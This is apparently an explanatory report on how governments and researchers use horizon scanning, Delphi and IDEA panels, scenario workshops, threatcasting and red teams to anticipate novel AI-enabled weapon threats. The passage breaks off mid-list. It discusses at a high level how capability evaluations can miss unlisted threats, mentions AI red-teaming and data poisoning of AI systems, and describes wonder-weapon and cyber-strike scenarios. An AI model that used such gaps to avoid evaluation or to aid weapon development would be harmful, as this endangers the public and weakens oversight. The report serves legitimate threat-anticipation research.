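# Horizon scanning and expert ideation for novel weapon threats from AI

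## What are these exercises, and why might they be needed?

Horizon scanning is a systematic search for early signs of developments that few people yet recognise. Governments, armed forces and research institutes use it, alongside expert panels, scenario workshops and red teams, to plan for technologies whose future they cannot predict from past data. RAND, an American research organisation with long ties to defence planning, developed the field's best-known technique, the Delphi method, in the 1950s. In some of these exercises, scientists, analysts and planners now try to name kinds of weapon that artificial intelligence might make possible, before anyone builds them.

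The case for holding them rests largely on a limit in the way people test AI models.

### Tests need a named danger

Developers and government institutes use capability evaluations to test whether a model can do a specified dangerous task. For cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists three main methods. Automated assessments put a fixed set of questions to the model. In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get harmful help from it. Human uplift trials compare how well people do a task with and without the model. One automated test, VCT, consists of 322 questions that virologists wrote about practical laboratory knowledge, and someone had to identify virology as an area of concern before the test could be written.

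Every evaluation of this kind starts from a threat model, an account of who might do what harm and by what route, which evaluators turn into tasks. If nobody has described a threat, a model can pass every test its developer sets without being tested for that threat. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) lists "unknown threat models" among five limitations of such testing, because it is hard to anticipate every plausible pathway to extreme harm.

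In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic risk from AI, point out that evaluators can test for the right ability and still underestimate it. On one benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a certain class of software flaws. When other researchers gave the same model better tools and instructions, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them with several attempts. More effort can at least partly correct this kind of error, but it doesn't help with an ability that nobody thought to test. Barnett and Thiergart give a reason to expect such abilities: models learn from different material than people do, and in different ways, so a language model also trained on genomic data might notice biological threats that human experts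 miss. They present this as a possibility and give no actual case. They add that evaluators sometimes train a model further to reveal what it can do, but this requires examples, and there are none for a new kind of threat.

An attacker has no reason to keep to the evaluators' list. Barnett and Thiergart argue that a test can rule out misuse only if the evaluators are better than attackers at finding routes to harm, and they think current evaluations fall short of this. Companies have not promised to look beyond the list either. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of twelve AI developers, and none received more than 10% for committing to a process for identifying new kinds of risk, though a company may do more than it has put in writing.

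### The methods and their names

Practitioners use the terms in this field loosely, so they need defining. *The Futures Toolkit* (2024), from the British Government Office for Science (GO-Science), describes horizon scanning as a group exercise in which scanners read widely in journals, newspapers, blogs and specialist research and write short notes on "weak signals", early hints that something is changing. Ten people each writing a one-page note a week will have sixty notes after six weeks, which the team then sorts and discusses. GO-Science's *A brief guide to futures thinking and foresight* has scanners look beyond the current parliamentary term.

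A horizon scan's purpose affects what it can find. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge distinguishes exploratory scanning, which searches for new issues, from issue-centred scanning, which gathers further signals about issues already identified. A team that tracks published work on a known pathogen is doing issue-centred scanning. It may do this very well and still never find a threat that nobody has identified, because it isn't looking for one.

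The Delphi method surveys experts anonymously over several rounds, letting them revise their answers after seeing the group's. In a variant called the IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate), experts look into a question, debate it openly and then give private estimates, which an organiser combines by formula. CSER notes that IDEA, unlike Delphi, does not aim for consensus.

A scenario workshop is a meeting in which participants work through detailed accounts of possible futures. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a series of these workshops at RAND, in which the organisers present a crisis caused by AI and participants, with someone playing the National Security Advisor, work out what it implies for the United States. A red team is a group whose sponsor asks it to think and act like an adversary. AI companies have borrowed the term for people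 who attack a model to see what it will reveal. In defence planning, the red team attacks a plan, a force or a country, and may use any means it can think of, including AI.

Foresight units are permanent offices that study future technology and threats for a government or an alliance. GO-Science's *Futures, Foresight and Emerging Technologies* mentions a central British foresight team, which works with the Cabinet Office, and futures or horizon-scanning teams in many government departments.

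Finally, an information hazard is the risk of spreading true information that could cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Any exercise that identifies a new weapon creates this risk, so organisers must decide what to write down and who may read it.

### Easier, better and new

AI might make a known weapon easier to get, make a known weapon more effective, or make a new kind of weapon possible. These three possibilities call for different preparations, although public discussion often groups them together as "AI and weapons of mass destruction."

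*Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025), testimony that RAND vice president Jim Mitre gave to a US Senate subcommittee in March 2025, has an example of each. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence across a wide variety of cognitive tasks. Mitre warned of a sudden "wonder weapon", which would be new. Mitre also described AI as a "malicious mentor" that takes an untrained person through the steps of making a dangerous weapon. In that case the weapon already exists, but more people might be able to make it. The third example is armed forces that adopt AI at scale, which makes their existing instruments work better and so shifts long-standing contests, such as that between forces that hide and forces that search for them.

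In the strict sense, a novel weapon threat is a new kind of weapon, meaning a way of causing mass harm or military defeat that is not on existing threat lists. It is not necessarily more dangerous than a known threat. A familiar pathogen in the hands of many more people could kill more of them than any exotic device. But evaluators have already written tests for familiar pathogens, while they cannot write one for an unlisted weapon until someone describes it.

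Specialists disagree about where the larger danger lies. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a volume from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, debates whether AGI would fundamentally alter the nuclear balance or would mainly put destructive capabilities in more hands. If the second view is right, better tests for known weapons threats matter more than exercises to identify new ones.

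### The wonder-weapon argument

Mitre imagines a leading laboratory announcing that its next model can do the work of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1% of human ones. A state with that model might find and exploit weaknesses in an enemy's computer defences so thoroughly that the enemy could not strike back by the same means. Mitre calls this a "splendid first cyber strike" and argues that whoever had the capability first would hold a large advantage. That advantage could upset the military balance in important regions, create new proliferation risks and speed up the race among states still trying to catch up.

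The best reason for holding these exercises is that AI might lead to a weapon that is both sudden and decisive, though nobody has shown that it could. Planners can watch a weapon that matures slowly and respond to it, and they can learn from the first use of one that isn't decisive. A sudden and decisive weapon would leave no time for either, so they could prepare only by having thought of it beforehand.

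In the testimony, Mitre calls the pace of progress towards AGI, and the world that would follow, "uncertain and hotly debated", and puts no probability on a wonder weapon. Mitre argues that AGI is plausible and its consequences serious enough to plan for. This is an argument for prudence, which one can accept while thinking the weapon unlikely. The testimony draws on a paper Mitre wrote with Joel Predd, a RAND colleague, and gives Mitre's own opinions, not RAND's.

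The example is also hard to classify as novel. Cyberattack is on every threat list, and developers test for it, but an attack so effective that it disarms the other side would be new. A known weapon that improves enough may do something no weapon has done before, and at that point there is no clear line between "better" and "new". In practice, a cyber evaluation would probably detect some of the growing skill but give its designers little information about whether a whole country's ability to retaliate was at stake.

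There is also a historical objection, that general-purpose technologies and long-run shifts in economic strength have often affected the balance of power more than particular weapons have. OpenAI argues this in a February 2026 paper on international security. Mitre's own testimony allows for something similar, citing research by the political scientist Michael Horowitz for the view that adopting a technology well matters more than inventing it first. Another objection is that belief in a wonder weapon can itself do harm. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), also published by RAND, argues that an all-out race driven by the expectation of an overwhelming first-mover advantage would seriously endanger the United States. The harm from a false alarm, a threat that an exercise lists but that never appears, therefore has to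 be weighed against the harm from a missed threat, one that appears without having been listed.

In a video that RAND published with the testimony, Mitre recommends that government officials look for "potential pathways to a wonder weapon" by giving military staff access to advanced AI and enough computing power to experiment. Mitre also recommends that they draw up plans in case China gets ahead by surprise. The search is meant to find military advantages as much as to warn of threats, and the same list of ideas would serve both purposes.

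### When a technology becomes a threat

Under one working definition, an emerging threat combines an early-stage capability, a vulnerability and capable actors in ways that are hard to mitigate. A striking laboratory result alone is therefore not a threat.

Mitre's cyber strike illustrates the four parts of the definition. The capability is the model's skill at finding flaws, the vulnerability is the flaws in the enemy's networks, and the actor is a state that has the model and is willing to use it. As mitigation, the enemy might use a similar model to repair the flaws first, or keep its means of retaliation off any network an attacker could reach. The strike would be decisive only if all such measures failed, and the testimony does not explain why they would. An exercise that only names a capability leaves the other three parts unexamined.

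Exercises about new weapons can easily take for granted that someone would want to build them. Glenn Cross and Seth Carus argue in *Frontiers in Political Science* (October 2025) that advances in biotechnology do not automatically lead to new national weapons programmes. The Center for Global Security Research at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (CGSR, 2026) summarises their article as a reply to alarmist readings of the threat from states. A government has to want the weapon, and other weapons may serve it better.

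An attacker also has to be able to make the weapon, and the obstacle is often tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down. Even a published method can be hard to reproduce without years of laboratory experience. A list of alarming publications therefore overstates the number of threats. Mitre acknowledges that knowing how to build a weapon of mass destruction is not the same as building one, but adds that AI agents able to carry out tasks may lower the barrier.

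How far AI can substitute for tacit knowledge therefore matters a great deal for known weapons. The VCT questions are meant to measure this, though a written test can cover only the part of a skill that someone has put into words. For a weapon that nobody has built, no one has the practical skill yet, and the first builders would have to acquire it by trial and error, with or without advice from AI.

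### Generating, ranking and forecasting

The exercises also differ in what their participants do. Participants may generate ideas that are not already on a list, rank the items on a list by importance or urgency, or forecast when an item will come true or how likely it is to do so. A group can be good at one of these tasks and poor at the others.

Generating ideas and ranking them also have different standards of success. A group that generates ideas has failed if it misses something important, but it can make many bad suggestions, because ranking is meant to remove them. GO-Science tells scanners to err on the side of including ideas, even ones that seem irrelevant at first. In the Delphi procedure it recommends, organisers ask each expert for about ten ideas in the opening round, and the later rounds only select and order those ideas. An unfamiliar weapon may well rank low in these later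 rounds, since the expert who proposed it may be the only one who has heard of it. To guard against this, the toolkit warns organisers not to write up only the highest-scoring issues.

Forecasting is less closely related to these exercises. GO-Science contrasts it with futures work in general. Most forecasting models project past trends and assume the system works in a fixed way, so they become less reliable over the long term as the system changes. CSER likewise describes foresight as exploring a range of possible futures rather than predicting one. It does ask for some numbers in its own scans, but tends to limit them to when an issue might emerge and how urgently it needs research.

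Many exercises that sound like searches for new threats start from a list the organisers have already drawn up. For the four workshops behind the National Academies' *Biological Threats in the Age of Emerging Biotechnology* (2026), a committee of experts chose the research areas and technologies for the case studies. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten RAND exercises in which 119 officials, analysts and other experts dealt with the accidental release of an AI-generated virus, and with states and other groups racing to acquire similar weapons. The participants exposed gaps in what the US government could do in such a crisis. The scenario already included the virus, so the exercises did not test whether the participants would have thought of it themselves.

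## How does an expert panel turn many suggestions into a short list?

When an exercise starts without a prepared list of issues, a few dozen experts with several suggestions each will produce more than any government can study, and many of the suggestions will be weak. The organisers need a way to cut the list that doesn't simply favour whoever argues most forcefully. Many use a variant of the Delphi method, which RAND researchers first applied to a different kind of problem.

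### A question about atomic bombs

RAND became an independent nonprofit in May 1948, mainly to give the US Air Force scientific and strategic advice. Air Force planners had some questions for which there were no data. heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs* recounts one such case. For a November 1951 study, RAND researchers asked seven experts how many atomic bombs of the Hiroshima and Nagasaki type the Soviet Union would need to do the United States irreparable damage.

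Four of the seven experts were economists, and the others were a specialist in physical vulnerability, a systems analyst and an electronics engineer. They answered questionnaires anonymously, and their first answers ranged from 50 bombs to 5,000. After further rounds, the range narrowed to between 167 and 360. The study stayed secret for about a decade, until two of the RAND researchers who developed the method published an abridged account, *An Experimental Application of the Delphi Method to the Use of Experts* (Dalkey and Helmer, 1963), in *Management Science*.

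Nobody ever found out whether 167 or 360 was nearer the truth. The narrowing shows that the experts came to agree more closely, which doesn't mean their estimates were accurate. Dalkey (1967), in *Delphi*, a paper for a symposium on long-range forecasting, concedes that where nobody can confirm an answer, one can say only that opinions converge. In a RAND exercise on strategic bombing, the experts' answers also revealed the outline of a model of the problem, which later work filled in. Dalkey thought this by-product was one of the exercise's most valuable results.

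The organisers had chosen the question in advance. They asked the seven experts to estimate a quantity and did not ask them what else the Soviet Union might do.

### What anonymity, rounds and feedback correct

Delphi's designers were reacting to the flaws of committees. Dalkey wrote that the member who talks most tends to sway a committee's opinion, though psychologists had found no significant correlation between that kind of influence and competence on the problem. Committees also produce a lot of "noise", irrelevant or repetitive material that hides the useful contributions, and they press their members to compromise. Dalkey adds that a group has at least as much misinformation available to it as any one of its members.

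Experts answer anonymously and in private, so nobody can defer to the most senior or most persistent person. The organisers control what passes between the experts to reduce noise. After each round, they send out a summary, typically the median answer and the interquartile range (the span of the middle half of the answers). They ask anyone whose answer falls well outside that range to justify it, circulate the reasons, collect counter-arguments and ask everyone to answer again. At the end, they report the median and any remaining disagreement. Experts are under less pressure to conform because they don't have to agree on a common position.

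Repeated rounds give experts a second chance to think and show them what others think. RAND tried to separate the two effects. In one experiment, 23 people answered twenty almanac-style factual questions, saw feedback from the group and answered again. A control group of 11 also answered twice, but without feedback or a reminder of their first answers. On eighteen of the twenty questions, the control group's answers converged about as much as the other group's and were just as accurate, so much of the benefit apparently came from thinking again.

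Feedback had some effect. In the group that received it, the middle half of the second answers lay within the first-round range on all twenty questions, compared with thirteen in the control group. Dalkey could not tell whether better information or social pressure caused the difference.

The whole panel reads the reasons of an expert with an unusual view, but that expert also has to do extra work, which they could avoid by moving towards the median. Their answer also has little effect on the median. If one of the seven bombing experts had answered 5,000 while the rest stayed at 360 or below, the panel's median would have been the same as if that expert had said 400. That is sensible when estimating a quantity, because a lone extreme answer is usually wrong, but in a search for threats that nobody else has noticed, the lone answer may be the one the organisers are looking for.

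### Thirty-eight experts and 83 issues

The IDEA protocol keeps Delphi's private scoring but restores the open discussion that Delphi's designers removed. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* (Kemp, Adam and colleagues, 2020) describes one use of the protocol in enough detail for others to repeat it. The scan covered all of bioengineering, from crops to the malicious use of neurochemistry, so only a few of its issues concerned weapons. The procedure would be much the same for a scan confined to weapons.

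Six experts recruited the panel, which had 38 members from six continents. Half had taken part in a similar scan in 2017. The organisers asked each participant for two to five specific issues that were "novel, plausible and high-impact". A whole topic such as genetically modified organisms was too broad, but an emerging change in how governments regulate them was specific enough.

After the organisers merged duplicates, the long list contained 83 issues, ten of which were combinations. They later merged another eight issues into four after reading the participants' comments. Merging could matter in a search for new weapons, because an unfamiliar proposal can easily look like a version of a familiar one.

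Participants then had about three weeks to score the list privately. Each participant gave every issue a different score from 0 to 1,000 for "suitability", which combined plausibility, novelty and impact. They also recorded whether they had heard of each issue before.

The organisers considered asking for separate scores on the three criteria but decided that this would burden participants for little benefit. They also chose not to ask participants how uncertain they were, because experts judge their own uncertainty poorly. In earlier work at RAND, Dalkey and colleagues asked people to rate their own competence or confidence. The ratings had no significant correlation with individual accuracy, although the researchers could usually identify a more confident subgroup that did slightly better than the whole group.

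### Putting the scorers on one scale

People use a scale of 0 to 1,000 in different ways. Some spread their scores across all of it, and others put everything between 600 and 700. If the organisers averaged the raw numbers, the people with widely spread scores would largely decide the order. Kemp and colleagues therefore converted each score into a z-score:

z = (x − m) / s

Here x is the score a participant gave to an issue, m is the mean of all that participant's scores, and s is the standard deviation of those scores, which measures how widely they spread around the mean. A z-score of +1 means that the participant scored the issue one standard deviation above their own average, whether they tend to score high or low.

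Take two invented scorers, Asha and Ben, and three issues. Asha gives scores of 900, 500 and 100, with a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 400. Ben gives 600, 660 and 630, with a mean of 630 and a standard deviation of 30. (These are sample standard deviations, which divide by one less than the number of scores.)

| Issue | Asha's score | Asha's z | Ben's score | Ben's z | Average score | Average z |
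|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | +1 | 600 | −1 | 750 | 0 |
| B | 500 | 0 | 660 | +1 | 580 | +0.5 |
| C | 100 | −1 | 630 | 0 | 365 | −0.5 |

Issue A easily has the highest raw average, although Ben ranked it last. With z-scores, Asha's and Ben's opposite opinions of A cancel out, and B comes first because Ben ranked it first and Asha ranked it in the middle.

The conversion assumes that Ben uses a narrow range of scores only out of habit. If he really thought the three issues were almost equally good, the formula makes his slight preference count as much as Asha's strong one. This problem is probably smaller with 83 issues and dozens of scorers than in the example, but it remains.

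Kemp and colleagues averaged the z-scores for each issue and kept the 41 highest, about half of the long list.

### The workshop

The organisers sent the 41 issues back to the participants in September 2019 and assigned each issue at least two "cynics", who had to research it in more depth. Including the person who had proposed it, at least three people on the panel would then know each issue well.

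Twenty-five of the 38 met in Cambridge on 9 October. They discussed each of the 41 issues for about ten minutes. An issue's proposer had to stay silent until at least three others had spoken, so that the cynics could introduce it more neutrally. Everyone then scored it again, anonymously. The group agreed to keep the top 20 issues, partly because these scored clearly higher than the rest and differed much less among themselves. Kemp and colleagues published the 20 without ranking them, to avoid giving a false impression of precision.

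These rules address much the same faults that Dalkey found in committees. The person most likely to dominate has to wait, the cynics bring relevant information, and nobody needs to compromise because the vote is private. However, 13 participants could not come to the meeting, including those from Peru, Zambia and Malaysia. According to *The Delphi method*, a chapter of an OTexts forecasting textbook, an important advantage of ordinary Delphi is that experts need not gather in one place, which makes it easier to recruit people with diverse skills.

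The second vote produced a very different order from the first. Eleven of the final 20 issues had ranked outside the top 20 in the private scoring before the workshop, as had four of the final top five. Kemp and colleagues conclude that deliberation shifted people's views.

The discussion probably did change the ranking, but other things could have changed it too. A third of the panel was missing the second time, so the second ranking averaged the opinions of a different group. People also revise their answers when someone simply asks them again, as RAND's control group did. Kemp and colleagues had no group that scored the issues twice without discussing them, so we can't tell how much of the change came from the discussion. Even a large change doesn't prove that the second list was better.

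The discussion hardly favoured unfamiliar issues, either. On average, 70.5% of participants had already heard of any given issue on the short list, compared with 69.0% for the final list. Those figures are high for a search for novelty, although specialists will have heard of many things that officials have not, and one purpose of such a scan is to inform officials. Still, the figure for an issue known only to its proposer would be about 3%, and nearly all the issues that reached the workshop must have been much better known than that.

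### One expert against the average

Averaging can eliminate an issue that only one expert takes seriously. For example, one member of a panel of 38 might be convinced that a single issue outweighs everything else on a list of 83, and give it 1,000 while scoring the other 82 from 0 to 81. The expert's z-score for that issue is about 8.8, which is extremely high, but it adds only 0.23 to the panel's average. If each of the other 37 members places the issue 0.3 standard deviations below their own average, its final score is slightly negative, and it would probably miss a cut that keeps the better half. This can happen whether the expert is fixated on a mistaken idea or is giving a correct warning that nobody else understands.

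The most relevant review of the problem is Goodwin and Wright's *The limits of forecasting methods in anticipating rare events* (2010). They examined eight methods, including Delphi, and found that all of them had weaknesses in anticipating rare events with large effects. They credit averaging with reducing the biases of individual experts, but describe a problem that arises before any averaging, in what people are able to imagine. People tend to judge an event likely if examples come easily to mind, so they may in effect give a probability of zero to something that has never happened. Experts can't correct this through experience, because rare events provide too little feedback to learn from.

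Goodwin and Wright think Delphi could help, because experts who exchange reasons may show one another what they have overlooked. But they say that in most Delphi exercises the organisers have passed on only the numbers. They suggest adding an "agent provocateur", a panellist assigned to submit forecasts distinctly different from everyone else's, along with a critique of the others' reasoning. The rest of the panel would see these contributions without knowing who wrote them.

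Kemp and colleagues cite this review as a reason for including devil's advocates in the bioengineering scan. They allowed two participants to propose more speculative and transformative issues at the start, and asked two others to challenge the dominant view during the workshop. They did not tell the group who had these roles.

The two devil's advocates who proposed issues submitted nine, of which six reached the short list and four (44%) reached the final 20. Only about 22% of everyone else's proposals (16 of 74) reached the final 20. But nine proposals is a small sample, and a random draw of 20 from all 83 issues would include four or more of them about one time in seven. The organisers may also have picked unusually inventive people for the role, in which case the licence to speculate would explain less of their success.

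Their proposals were only slightly less familiar than the rest, since 68% of participants had heard of them, compared with 70% for all issues. Kemp and colleagues point out that the figure falls to 61% without the two best-known proposals, but removing the best-known proposals from any set would lower its figure.

This experience gives some support to the idea that experts hold back their more speculative suggestions unless somebody asks for them. Using devil's advocates therefore helps with threats that nobody would otherwise have proposed. It does much less for a proposal that most of the panel finds implausible, because the devil's advocates' issues had to pass the same averaged vote as the others. Four passed and five failed. Whether any of those five was grave but unlikely would be the best test of the method, but this can't be determined from the scores because each participant combined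 plausibility and impact into a single number.

Kemp and colleagues give no separate result for the workshop's devil's advocates, who had a different task. Goodwin and Wright cite an experiment in which groups rated their own recommendations more highly after structured conflict, with either a devil's advocate or two opposed teams, than after a discussion aimed at consensus. Participants' opinions of their own work are weak evidence that the work was better. Goodwin and Wright also cite research showing that sincere dissent leads people to search for more information than an assigned devil's advocate does, although groups tend to dislike the sincere dissenter. Concealing the role, as Kemp and colleagues did, may partly overcome the weakness of assigned dissent, since the others have no reason to discount an objection as play-acting.

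The cynics may help an unusual idea as much as the devil's advocates do. Goodwin and Wright mention a finding that the chance of a fact coming up in a group discussion is proportional to the number of members who already know it. A fact known to one expert in 25 is therefore likely to go unmentioned. The organisers made such facts more likely to come up by having two more people study each issue, but only for issues that had survived the first vote.

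Organisers could also change the vote itself. They could collect separate scores for plausibility and impact, and set aside a few places for issues that score very high on impact alone. They could look at the spread of scores as well as the average, because an issue that three people rate far above everything else can have the same average as one that everybody finds mildly interesting. Kemp and colleagues published all their anonymised score sheets, so anyone can look for issues that only a few people rated very highly. Organisers of a scan for weapons might not be able to publish theirs.

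### Comparisons with meetings and simple averages

Researchers have been testing Delphi against other ways of pooling judgement since the 1960s. In the summer of 1967, RAND divided ten graduate students into two groups of five and gave them twenty almanac questions. Each group answered ten by anonymous questionnaire and ten in a structured discussion. In the discussions, a randomly chosen leader listed the relevant information and possible approaches on a blackboard, and the group then agreed on an estimate. Dalkey and colleagues expected the discussions to produce better answers, because people can exchange more information face to face.

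The questionnaires were, if anything, somewhat more accurate than group discussion, though the difference was statistically significant on only one measure. Dalkey concluded that the median of anonymous guesses collected beforehand would have been more accurate than the consensus the groups reached after a fairly thorough discussion. More rounds did not always improve the questionnaire answers, which were better in the second round than in the fourth, perhaps because the students were tired or had run out of useful information.

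Ten students are too few to support a firm conclusion. *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (Rowe and Wright, 1999) reviews the accumulated experiments. In twelve studies, Delphi did better than a simple average of answers from people who never interacted; it did worse in two and tied in two. Compared with ordinary meetings, it did better in five studies, worse in one, and tied in two. Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that Delphi outperforms other structured procedures, so having some structure may matter more than which structure is used.

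Many of these experiments used students and simplified versions of the method. Rowe and Wright think that a Delphi exercise run to the original specification might do better than the laboratory version. An earlier experiment of theirs, which Goodwin and Wright describe, suggests one reason. Participants who saw other people's reasons changed their forecasts less often than those who saw only statistics or received no feedback, but their changes tended to make the forecasts more accurate. The other participants made larger changes, which generally did not help.

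Sackman's *Delphi Assessment* (1974), which RAND itself published, was harsher. It judged conventional Delphi unreliable and scientifically unvalidated, and recommended replacing it with more rigorous questionnaires, except perhaps as an informal aid to thought. The later experiments suggest that this was too severe a judgement of Delphi's accuracy. But *Introduction to Paper and Commentaries on the Delphi Technique*, which accompanied Rowe and Wright's review, notes that validation studies are few and often leave out relevant conditions.

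The evidence for IDEA is more recent. Kemp and colleagues cite early studies by Anca Hanea and others in which it performed well relative to prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if a stated event occurs. Hanea and colleagues also found that letting participants share information makes Delphi-style forecasts more accurate. The students in RAND's 1967 experiment, which seems to contradict this finding, had to agree on one answer, while IDEA participants return to private estimates after talking. Discussion may be useful as long as the group doesn't have to reach a consensus.

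The results in favour of Delphi and IDEA concern the accuracy of estimates. The researchers compared each group's answers to prewritten questions with the truth. The comparison with prediction markets had to work this way because, as Goodwin and Wright observe, nobody can write a contract on an event without knowing that it might happen. These experiments are therefore a reason to trust a panel's estimates somewhat more than a committee's, but they have less bearing on whether the panel would think of an unlisted weapon. To test that, an experimenter would have to count the good ideas each kind of panel produced, and it might take decades to learn which ideas about future weapons were good.

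## How do workshops, games and red teams look for unlisted threats?

A panel can score only the threats that someone has suggested. Organisers use workshops, games and red teams to help people think of more, by placing them in an imagined situation and asking what could happen there. The organisers always fix part of that situation in advance, so participants can invent threats only in the part they leave open.

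### Scenario workshops

In the simplest kind of scenario workshop, the organisers write several future scenarios and divide the participants among them. The *STS Scenarios Workshop Facilitation Guide* (2023), from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), recommends four groups, each with one scenario to discuss and as wide a mix of backgrounds as possible.

Other workshops have the participants write the scenarios. Joinson, Ryan and colleagues ran two of these in London for a British cybersecurity research network and describe them in *Technology Trends and Horizon-Scanning Report 1* (2026). Twenty-one people attended the workshop on AI and 19 attended the one on robotics and automation, with five at both. One aim was to find technologies that adversaries could exploit to create novel threats.

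The participants first imagined how politics, the economy and the environment might look in ten years, and wrote a news headline from that time. Small groups then combined a technology with a social problem, such as service robots with an ageing population, and asked "what if?" They put one of their answers at the centre of a "futures wheel", a diagram on which they drew its direct consequences and then the consequences of those. Finally, they filled in a form about what this meant for cybersecurity, which existing tools might help and what research was missing.

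This design lets people arrive at a threat without choosing it from a list of attacks. The London groups discussed attacks on medical implants and on the minds of people who use neurotechnology, robots that abuse the trust of the people they live with, and the slow poisoning of data on which AI systems depend. But Joinson and colleagues found that the discussions tended towards broad effects on society, and that turning them into specific cases took further work. Bioengineering got less attention because of who took part.

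The workshops also came late. A desk search had produced more than 80 technologies, which the researchers cut to 63 and then, after a first Delphi survey, to 32. They acknowledge that technologies they dropped, such as opto-electronics, may still have effects that nobody anticipated. Ranking technologies before anyone has tried to imagine their misuse risks discarding those that could lead to an unfamiliar threat.

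A 2019 workshop in Hamburg dealt directly with future weapons. Two participants, Roessing and Forsythe (2020), drew on its discussions in *The war for the future* to depict the year 2040, combining several scenarios and exaggerating how they interact. Insurgents use swarms of cheap drones protected against electronic attack, and a navy closes sea lanes with autonomous underwater weapons. Roessing and Forsythe write that "it is our world, only more so", and most of the weapons they describe are existing ones in greater numbers, at lower cost or with better coordination.

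### Threatcasting

Threatcasting starts from a particular harm and works backwards. The futurist Brian David Johnson developed it, and a laboratory at Arizona State University has used it with the Army Cyber Institute at West Point, the US military academy. Participants come from the armed forces, government, industry and universities. They first hear specialists talk about technology, society and conflict, and note what each finding might lead to.

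Small groups then use these notes to imagine one person in one place, usually about ten years ahead, who suffers a specific harm. They have to say who caused it, how, and what the victim experienced. Next they work back to the present. They identify "gates", which are points where defenders could act to prevent or reduce the harm, and "flags", which are events outside the defenders' control that would show the threat getting closer. They also set out steps that defenders should take over the following years. Analysts compare all the groups' stories to look for patterns. *The New Dogs of War* (Johnson and colleagues, 2017) applied the method to weapons that use AI.

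A story about a particular victim needs an attacker, a weakness and a failure of defence as well as a technology, so participants can't stop at an alarming capability. Horizon scanners can also watch for the flags afterwards. But a detailed story tends to feel more likely than a vague one, even though every added detail makes it less likely that events will match the whole story. A group that has worked out one route to a harm may also pay too little attention to other routes, which would have different flags.

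### Technology games

NATO's Disruptive Technology Assessment Game gives military planners invented equipment, presented on "Ideas of Systems" cards, to see whether it changes what they would do. The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies' *Michel Rademaker will lead a Disruptive Technology Assessment Game in Madrid* announces a four-day game in which technicians, operational analysts and military officers from eight NATO and partner countries were to play through four scenarios. The slides *Concept Development Assessment Games* describe a closely related game in which a Blue team (one's own side) and a Red team (the adversary), each with military and technical experts, make plans with the cards and confront each other in front of a board.

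Canada's version of the game has a separate stage for inventing what is on the cards. *2010 Methodology for Assessing Disruptions (MAD) Game Part I Report and Analysis* (Adlakha-Hutcheon, Hazen and colleagues, 2012) describes a two-day session in Ottawa in October 2010 with 24 participants from defence research centres and the armed forces. Two "Purple" teams consisted of scientists with a military adviser, and a Red team of officers with a scientific adviser. The organisers gave the teams a list of potentially disruptive technologies and a scenario in the Horn of Africa with five missions, including freeing a kidnapped VIP and fighting piracy.

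The Purple teams invented systems to help Canadian forces carry out the missions, then tried them out against the Red team, which looked for weaknesses. The Purple teams produced 18 cards and the Red team produced 13. The organisers also invited everyone to write cards independently, which added another 16, about a third of the 47 total.

In the second stage, officers would plan a mission without a card and then plan it again with one. The difference between the plans would show how disruptive the card was. This is a better test than asking people whether an idea sounds impressive, but it measures disruption only within the chosen mission. A system that made no difference to a hostage rescue might still be decisive in another kind of war. Such small missions also give players little reason to think about mass harm, and the list of technologies steered them towards areas the defence ministry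 was already watching.

Competition between the teams had mixed effects. Adlakha-Hutcheon and colleagues credit it with exposing weaknesses and encouraging new ideas, but they recommend adding a session in which the Purple and Red teams improve the cards together, because the teams tended to try to win. Van Der Hulst reports that players in earlier games at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, generally found it hard to abandon their current way of thinking, and that nearly all of them were military personnel, with very few civilian experts.

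### Science-fiction writers on the red team

The French defence ministry recruited outsiders, mainly science-fiction writers, to imagine threats to France between 2030 and 2060. Its innovation agency announced the project, Red Team Défense, in 2019, and the university Paris Sciences et Lettres ran it. The team had about ten members, including some illustrators and designers.

Academic scientists advised the writers on whether their ideas were plausible, and military staff considered how the armed forces might respond. The results were stories with illustrations and short films. The ministry published some and kept others secret. One published story is about a pirate nation that grows out of communities displaced by climate change. In another, people live in separate digital realities, and the army struggles to protect a population that doesn't agree on what is happening.

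In both stories, much of the threat comes from a change in society, so a search that starts from a list of technologies would be less likely to find either threat. Fiction writers also have practice in keeping an unfamiliar world consistent, which a group of officers may not have. But their profession rewards a good story, and a dull threat may be just as dangerous. The scientists who remove impossible ideas may also remove some that only seem impossible.

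It is hard to say how much the writers added. To find out, the ministry would have to give a group of officers the same brief and the same amount of time, then have judges compare the results without knowing who wrote them. Outsiders may be most useful when they work with insiders, because a novelist is unlikely to know which military system has an unprotected weakness, and an officer who does know may never have considered who would want to exploit it.

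### The Ottawa workshop

On 26 March 2025, the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, and the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet, held a full-day workshop on AI and national security. About 30 people took part, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and AI industry representatives. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, explains how the organisers built the scenarios and summarises the discussions.

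The organisers picked three uncertainties about AI in 2030. Its capabilities might follow any of five paths, from a stall to superintelligence, which they define roughly as AI that vastly exceeds people across most or all cognitive abilities. People might or might not be able to control the AI. The frontier might have many developers, a few, or only one. This gives 5 × 2 × 3 = 30 combinations.

A grid like this makes its designers consider combinations that they might otherwise overlook. However, the organisers then discarded most of the 30, and the participants discussed only the following futures:

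- AI progress stalls, but people adopt existing systems widely.
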